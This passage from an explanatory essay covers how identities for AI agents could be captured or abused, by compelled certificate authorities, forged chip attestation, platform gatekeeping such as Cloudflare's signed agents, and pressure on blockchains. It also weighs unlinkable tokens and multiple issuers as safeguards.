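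Chips are the slowest to change. Current Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP processors sign their reports with elliptic-curve keys, which relying parties can't replace themselves. A chip also needs a public key to check its firmware when it starts. D'Onghia and Lioy explain that replacing this key after a theft often requires a firmware update, so the update mechanism must be secure. They prefer hash-based signatures for firmware because firmware signatures must stay trustworthy for many years. For attestation reports, which a chip produces on demand, they favour speed and cite a comparison in which FN-DSA performed best.

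LMS and XMSS are unsuitable for agents because each signature uses up part of the private key, and using the same part twice can let others forge signatures. A manufacturer that signs a few firmware releases a year can track which parts it has used, but two copies of a running agent would start from the same record and soon reuse a part.

During the change, the startup can sign each order twice, once with the old algorithm and once with the new one. If the airline requires both signatures, an attacker has to break both algorithms. If it accepts either signature so that older agents keep working, the attacker only has to break the weaker algorithm. The new key therefore doesn't protect the airline against forged orders until the airline stops accepting the old signature by itself.

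## Control by governments and dominant companies

A government doesn't have to steal an issuer's key if it can order the issuer to sign. A large company doesn't have to break any cryptography if most websites follow its list of acceptable agents. Both are forms of capture, in which one party gains at least one of these powers over other people's identities:

- to forge an identity that others accept as genuine;
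- to deny somebody an identity or take it away;
- to link a person's actions in different places;
- to decide which issuers others must accept.

The power to link a person's activities doesn't always come with the power to revoke her credentials. For example, a hotel and an airline lounge can link a guest's visits by comparing records, but they can't cancel her passport.

| System | Who could forge? | Who could deny? | Who could link? | Who chooses the issuers? |
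|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate authorities | Any accepted authority, for any domain | The authority; whoever controls the domain's registration | The authority, if browsers ask it for a certificate's status | Browser and operating system makers, unless a law overrides them |
| PGP web of trust | An introducer, but only to users who rated her | No single party | Anyone who reads the published signatures | Each user |
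| Decentralized identifiers with public registries | Credential issuers; under did:web, whoever controls the domain | Credential issuers; some registry operators | Anyone who reads the registry | Each relying party, perhaps guided by a scoring service |
| Government digital identity | The state and its approved issuers | The state | Issuers, if services pass credentials back to them; in Aadhaar, the central authority | The state |
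| Hardware attestation | The chip maker | The chip maker | Anyone who sees the same chip number twice | Relying parties, from a few chip makers |
| Platforms that host agents | The platform | The platform | The platform | The platform; network companies decide which agents get through |

The web of trust looks best in this comparison, mostly because no participant has much power over the others. However, few people used it, and the systems with more users all give someone more control.

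### Orders to a certificate authority

Soghoian and Stamm's *Certified Lies* describes the compelled certificate creation attack. In the airline case, an agency would order a certificate authority in its country to certify the agency's own key for the airline's domain. The agency would then divert the agent's traffic, present this certificate, and pass the messages on to the real airline. The agent would see a valid certificate chain, and the agency could read the traveller's passport number. With a false certificate for the startup's domain, the agency could also pass off its own keys as the startup's and sign orders with them.

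Soghoian and Stamm had no direct evidence that any government had done this, but they found products on sale for doing it. The computer scientist Matt Blaze describes them as ready-made systems that let law enforcement and intelligence agencies intercept encrypted traffic using look-alike certificates from cooperative authorities. He takes the products' maturity as a sign that such surveillance was already common. Their sale is decent evidence of demand, but it doesn't show which authorities cooperated or whether any did so under orders.

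The digital rights group EFF pointed out that browsers at the time did not warn users when a familiar site's certificate suddenly came from a different authority. Transparency logs have since made the attack harder to hide from browser users, but many agents run on software that doesn't check the logs, so they may be easier targets than the people they work for.

### Kazakhstan's national certificate

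Kazakhstan tried to intercept traffic openly. The Hacker News' *Google, Mozilla, Apple Block Kazakhstan's Root CA Certificate to Prevent Spying* (2019) reports that the country's major internet providers were forcing customers to install a government root certificate called Qaznet Trust Network. The usual defences didn't apply, because browsers normally accept roots that users have installed and don't require log timestamps for certificates under them. Browsers accept these roots because many employers use them to inspect traffic on their own networks.

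In early August 2019 Kazakhstan's authorities said they had finished testing the certificate and posted instructions for removing it. They called the programme a successful pilot and, according to EFF, said they might use it again. Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked the certificate on 21 August anyway. Mozilla's senior director of trust and security said the company doesn't "take actions like this lightly", according to IntelliNews' *Google, Mozilla and Apple block Kazakhstan "trust" certificate*. Mozilla's *"Certificate cannot be trusted" warning in Kazakhstan* explains that Firefox treats the certificate as invalid even if the user installed it.

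Kazakhstan's government tried again in December 2020, in the capital. MacRumors' *Apple and Other Browser Makers Ban Kazakhstan HTTPS Certificate* (2020) reports that internet providers had to block foreign sites, including Google and Twitter, for anyone who hadn't installed the new certificate. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla blocked the new certificate too.

The browser makers stopped the state from forging websites' identities in their browsers, but the state could still deny access. Residents who refused the certificate couldn't reach Google, and those who installed it got an error message. Losing access is probably better than unnoticed surveillance. The block covered only browsers, so an agent that used its computer's own list of trusted roots could have gone on accepting the government's certificate.

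The same episode shows how much power the browser makers have. Four American companies overruled both a government and the settings on people's own computers. Few people outside the Kazakh government objected to the result, but the companies could use the same mechanism against an issuer that users had freely chosen.

### Article 45 of the eIDAS regulation

European legislators wanted to limit the power of a few foreign companies to decide which European certificate issuers are trusted. The 2024 regulation that created the EU's digital identity wallet amended an older law, eIDAS. Article 45 of the amended law covers qualified website certificates, which name the person or company behind a site. Member states supervise the issuers and put them on official lists. Supporters argued that visitors should be able to see who runs a website and that the foreign companies shouldn't decide alone which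 issuers to trust.

In November 2023, as negotiators were finishing the text, more than 500 researchers signed an open letter against it. They feared that any member state could place an issuer on the list, have it certify a false key for any website, and intercept the traffic of people throughout the EU. Browser makers had removed DigiNotar, but they would have needed official permission to remove an issuer on this list.

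The final text requires browsers to recognize qualified certificates and display the names in them in a user-friendly way. A browser maker may take precautions only if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or loss of integrity affecting particular certificates. It must report these to the European Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificates' qualified status in place, it asks the browser maker to end the precautions.

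According to a recital, an explanatory passage in the law's preamble, the duty of recognition doesn't affect browser makers' freedom to secure domains and encrypt traffic as they think best. The dispute depends on how much weight that passage carries. Read naturally, it lets a browser keep using its own list of authorities for the encrypted connection and consult the EU's list only for the name it displays. A bad issuer could then put a false company name on a website but couldn't intercept anyone's traffic. But a recital only guides how courts read a law and can't override its articles, so a court that read the duty more broadly could revive the researchers' fears.

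Even the narrow reading limits browser makers' discretion. Chrome rejected eMudhra's future certificates because the company gave unconvincing answers about its key management. If a European issuer's answers were equally poor, Chrome could apparently still refuse its certificates for encryption, but would need evidence about particular certificates to stop displaying the names in them.

### A valid report from a false machine

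A government could also seek a chip maker's help. AMD certifies the keys its processors use to sign attestation reports. If an intelligence agency persuaded or forced AMD to certify an extra key, which the agency kept on an ordinary, unprotected computer, the agency could write a report with the measurement the airline expects, include the airline's nonce, and sign it. The signature, the nonce and the chain of certificates up to AMD's root would all be correct, even though the agency could read everything the supposedly protected program did. Intel or NVIDIA could in principle certify such a key for their own products.

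A manufacturer could forge attestation reports, though no case has been documented. TEE.fail showed that outsiders with one extracted key can forge reports that pass the usual checks, and a manufacturer wouldn't need to extract a key.

Proof of custody would help only partly. If the airline accepted only processors whose numbers a hosting company had certified, it would reject an invented number. But a cooperating manufacturer could copy the number of a real, certified processor into the false certificate. If the scheme also required evidence from the cloud company's own security component, the agency would have to recruit that company too. The chipmakers Intel, AMD and NVIDIA and the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all American, so one government could issue orders to both kinds of company.

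A government agency probably wouldn't risk a chip maker's reputation to watch someone buy a $390 ticket, but it might do so to copy a secret model or read a foreign ministry's correspondence. If the only question is which model produced an answer, a cryptographic proof of inference can answer it without requiring trust in the chip maker, though it takes many times more computation than running the model.

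### Platforms that keep the whole record

Private companies can gain the same powers without any law. If one platform verifies the traveller, hosts her agent, issues its keys and logs its purchases, it can easily say who sent the agent that booked the flight. SpruceID's *Who Sent This Agent?*, from a company that builds digital identity systems for governments, acknowledges this advantage but warns that the platform also gains a detailed history of what people do with their agents. That history makes it harder for users to leave the platform and gives governments a single company from which to demand records.

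Such a platform could also close the traveller's account, which would take away her agent, its keys and its reputation. If the platform holds the agent's key, it could forge an order she never requested, and the only log that might reveal the forgery belongs to the platform. A grant signed by her own device would limit such forgery, because the platform can't produce one.

Agents make the linking power more serious than it was with web browsing. Flanagan compares knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing what that person told their agent. The person might have asked for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. These instructions reveal the person's health, budget and plans, while the list of websites would only hint at them.

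Splitting the work among companies doesn't necessarily protect the principal from tracking. According to SpruceID, attaching the principal's identity to every message so that each company handling it can check it creates a "distributed tracking mesh", in which the model company, the browsing service and the airline can all watch the principal.

### Cloudflare's signed agents

An agent also has to reach the airline's website, and its requests may pass through a network company such as Cloudflare, which filters traffic and speeds up delivery for its customers' sites. *Cloudflare’s Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* (Hogg and Hwang, 2025) puts Cloudflare's share at roughly 20% of all websites and over 80% of the sites that use such a service.

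In August 2025 Cloudflare introduced a category called signed agents. Lee explains in *The age of agents* that a company applies through a form in Cloudflare's dashboard, signs its agents' requests with Web Bot Auth, and agrees to follow Cloudflare's policy. Website owners can then set rules for signed agents as a group. The first agents Cloudflare admitted included ChatGPT's agent and Cloudflare's own remote browser.

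The programmer Jordi Montes objected that Cloudflare had built "an allowlist for the open web". The Torment Nexus' *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, which quotes him, notes that he has his own service for agents' payments, which gives him an interest in the outcome. Montes agrees that agents need identities, but wants each request to carry proof of delegation that any website can check without a particular company's approval. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, likewise accepts signed requests as the right tool but objects to Cloudflare's position as arbiter. tianpan.co's *Your Agent Is Someone Else's Bot Problem* (2026) warns that the web will have replaced a spam problem with a gatekeeper problem if agent identity works only when a few network companies keep the list.

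These critics worry about a power that Cloudflare has used before. It withdrew its services from KiwiFarms, a forum known for vicious trolling, leaving the site open to attack. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, made the decision even though he called it dangerous for an infrastructure company.

Cloudflare has answered the general complaint by opening up the lists. Its *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposes a simple list format in which each line gives the web address of an agent's public keys. Anyone can publish a list, and a website can combine several or write its own. *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), also from Cloudflare, says that "no single gatekeeper should control participation". Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) presents the company's tools as a way for site owners to decide who gets in and to charge for access.

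The reply is right about the technology. Web Bot Auth is an open protocol, so the airline can check signatures without Cloudflare, and a startup that Cloudflare rejects can ask the airline to add it manually. But the startup can't ask millions of small websites to do the same, and most of their owners will probably never compare lists. Hogg and Hwang made this point about Cloudflare's default blocking of AI crawlers, which covers so many sites that it works almost like a rule for the internet.

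Cloudflare now also sells to both websites and the people who use agents. *Cloudflare just launched a permanent ID tool and wallet for AI shopping* (Roberts, 2026) reports that since August users have been able to get a permanent web address from Cloudflare as an identity, assign it to their agents, and add a wallet with spending limits. Users can stay pseudonymous, but the permanent address makes a person's purchases easy to link even without their name. Because Cloudflare also filters agents for websites, it has an incentive to favour agents that carry its own ID, though there is no evidence that it has done so.

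The courts have made these filters more important. In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted an injunction that had kept the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent off Amazon. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the agent "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). It regarded the user, not Perplexity, as the one accessing the site (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). It also said the injunction "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*). In September the court left its ruling in place.

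The ruling limits what website owners can ask a court to forbid, at least while the case continues. It doesn't require them to let agents through, so a retailer that can't get an injunction has more reason to buy a filter that blocks agents.

Cloudflare's latest proposal is a Hashed User ID, which would let a website block one abusive customer of a hosted agent without blocking everyone else who uses it (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). This would solve the airline's problem with the startup's ten thousand copies. The ID would protect privacy only if each website received a different hash for the same person. Cloudflare plans to take the work to standards bodies through a coalition whose members it hasn't named.

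### The case against mandatory IDs

So far, IDs for AI agents are mostly optional. They could become compulsory by law, or in practice if enough websites refused agents without one. Critics argue that this would create a system of mass control, whatever its designers intended.

They first argue that an issuer certifying an agent as safe would have to examine its model, instructions and memory. A personal agent's memory may include its owner's illnesses, travel plans, debts and love affairs. The issuer would hold such details about millions of people in a form that software could search immediately. Governments would want access, and in a country without independent courts nobody could refuse them.

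Another concern is that if people rely on agents to shop, bank and fill in official forms, cancelling an agent's ID becomes a severe punishment that requires no trial. If a journalist's agent lost its ID, it might no longer be able to book her a train, renew her prescription or pay her rent. She could do these things herself only while businesses still offered a way to do so.

The main argument against anonymity is that it protects people who harm others. Suppose a fake airline's agent takes the traveller's $390 and disappears. Without a link to a person or company, she has nobody to sue and the police have no lead. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent. SpruceID adds that unless somebody vouches for the chain, a legitimate agent, a stolen credential and a convincing clone can look alike.

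The reply is convincing for agents that take money, sign contracts or handle other people's data. It is much weaker for an agent that compares fares, since reading a public page harms nobody unless the agent does it thousands of times a minute, which a rate limit can prevent. Requiring an ID also deters fraudsters only if most of the web shuts out agents without one, so a stricter rule deters more fraud but does more harm to the journalist.

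One compromise would require IDs only for agents of businesses and public bodies, and exempt personal agents unless a court ordered otherwise. This puts the burden on organizations that already have to register. But a dishonest business can evade the rule by pretending to be a person or by paying many people to run its agents.

### Tokens that nobody can link

Several designs try to give the airline some assurance without giving anybody the whole record. Selective disclosure, which the European wallet uses, hides the facts in the traveller's credential that a service doesn't need. Even with single-use credentials, her card number or network address can link her visits. The airline can also ask for more than it needs and refuse to sell to anyone who declines.

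Unlinkable tokens go further. In Privacy Pass, an IETF standard, an issuer signs a token without seeing it. One version uses RSA, in which the issuer has a public key (*N*, *e*) and a private number *d* that undoes *e*:

1. The traveller's device picks a random token *t* and a random number *r*, and sends the issuer H(*t*) · *r*ᵉ mod *N*, where H is a hash function.
2. The issuer checks something about her, for example that she has solved a puzzle, and raises what it received to the power *d*. The result is H(*t*)ᵈ · *r* mod *N*.
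3. The device divides by *r*. That leaves H(*t*)ᵈ, an ordinary signature on *t*.

The airline can verify the signature with the issuer's public key and refuse a token already spent. If the airline later shows the token to the issuer, the issuer can't tell whose it is, because it never saw *t* or the finished signature. Cloudflare handles billions of these tokens a day, mostly for services that hide their users' network addresses.

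The same property protects misbehaving agents. If an agent receives 100 tokens and turns abusive after using the first, nobody can find and cancel the other 99. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), an IETF draft, states that anonymous credentials let a website limit a bot's request rate but not keep a list of banned bots or audit what one did. Cloudflare says a system can have any two of decentralization, anonymity and accountability, but not all three. Newer designs, such as Anonymous Credit Tokens, try to avoid this tradeoff by letting a client prove that it has a good history with a service without revealing which client it is.

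Tokens also don't prevent the traveller from being matched by network address, cookies or timing. The airline needs her name for the ticket, so unlinkable tokens are much more useful when the agent searches for fares than when it places the final order.

The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* reports on PACT, a planned extension of Privacy Pass with no announced launch date. In theory, according to TechSpot (2026), a website would learn that a visitor should be admitted, but not who she is, which other sites she has visited, or who has vouched for her. If PACT works, it would reduce the power to link visitors to their identities and activity on other sites, but it could increase the power to choose issuers, because a few browser makers and one network company would be designing the system for admitting visitors.

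Cloudflare acknowledges part of this danger, writing that "infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties". For example, a website might start by asking for proof that a visitor solved a puzzle and later demand proof that she has a recent phone from an approved manufacturer. The company proposes a good test: whether anybody can still build their own device and browser and use the web. If device attestation from specific manufacturers becomes the only workable signal, it says, "we should stop". Nobody is responsible for enforcing this test.

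### Sealed names and rival issuers

The intermediary that holds the traveller's name until a court asks for it could be what SpruceID calls an "identity trust", such as a bank or an independent organization. The identity trust would also issue her agent's credentials.

This protects her against curious companies, but how well it does so depends on the courts. A judge may approve requests without reading them, and a government may issue secret orders. A thief may also copy the trust's records. Dividing the record between organizations in two countries, so that both must cooperate to reveal a name, makes a secret order or a single theft less useful. It also slows honest investigations, and a fraud victim may have to persuade two legal systems.

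Having several issuers limits each one's power to deny applicants, because someone rejected by one can try another. It also raises the risk that at least one issuer is corrupt or compromised. As a hypothetical example, if each of five independent issuers has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a given applicant and a 1% yearly chance of being corrupt or compromised, the chance that all five wrongly refuse the applicant is 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one is corrupt or compromised in a given year is about 4.9%.

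| Rule | Chance that she can't get accepted | Yearly chance that a false identity gets accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One issuer only | 10% | 1% |
| Any one of five issuers is enough | 0.001% | 4.9% |
| Any two of five issuers must agree | 0.05% | 0.1% |

Letting any one of the five issuers vouch for her almost eliminates wrongful refusals but makes forgery about five times as likely. Web certificates have the same weakness. Requiring two issuers to agree improves both figures, but two organizations then know about her. The figures hold only if the issuers are independent, and a government that can give orders to all five can still exclude her.

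Unlinkable tokens also make competition harder. Cloudflare admits that new issuers struggle to get established, because a website can't report back on whether the visitors an issuer vouched for behaved well, so websites may stay with the issuers they already know.

### Pressure on a decentralized ledger

Supporters of blockchains argue that nobody can capture them because nobody owns them. Their case is strong for the record itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that public blockchains are supposed to stay available even when an adversary controls some of the computers that run them. If a share *s* of block producers refuses to include a transaction, it waits 1/(1 − *s*) blocks on average. Even with 90% refusing and a new block every 12 seconds, the traveller would wait about two minutes to register her identifier.

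That calculation no longer holds if a majority also refuses to build on blocks that contain her transaction. On Ethereum, voting power depends on how much currency a party has locked up as a deposit rather than how many computers it runs, so large holders and services that pool other people's deposits have more of it. A group with over half of the deposits could keep her transaction out until the other participants organized against it, and one with over a third could stop new blocks from becoming final.

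The law can push ledger operators to exclude transactions. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program on Ethereum that hides where money came from. Within months, most new blocks passed through intermediaries that left out transactions with the sanctioned addresses. The transactions still got through, but more slowly. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025, after an appeals court ruled that it had exceeded its authority. The ledger therefore withstood pressure better than most companies would have, although many of its operators complied.

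Governments can prosecute the people who write the software, who are easier to find. A Dutch court convicted one of Tornado Cash's developers of money laundering in 2024. Maintainers also have some power over a network's records. In 2016, after a thief took about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO, Ethereum's developers released a version of the software that moved the money back, and most of the network adopted it. A large enough coalition could reassign an identifier on Ethereum the same way, though no company could do it alone.

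Wallet makers are another point of control. Most MetaMask users reach Ethereum through servers run by the wallet's parent company. In March 2022, some users in Venezuela lost access when the company mistakenly applied new sanctions rules too broadly. The blockchain was still working normally, and users who knew which setting to change could connect through other servers. Government credentials depend on even fewer companies, because the wallets that hold them usually run on phones with software from Apple or Google.

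A decentralized system that uses trusted hardware still depends on the companies that make the chips. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, builders construct nearly half of Ethereum's blocks with trusted computing. A false hardware report couldn't forge the traveller's signature, but it might let a dishonest builder read transactions it had promised to keep private.

Ownership is also concentrated in the agent registries. One percent of wallets own more than half of the ERC-8004 agents on Ethereum and on Base, so a court order to one large platform could affect thousands of agents at once.

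Decentralization does little to limit the power to link, because a public ledger permanently shows every change to everyone. It does even less to limit the power to decide which issuers others must accept. A government that can't remove the traveller's identifier from a blockchain can still forbid airlines to accept it, and airlines will obey to keep their licences.
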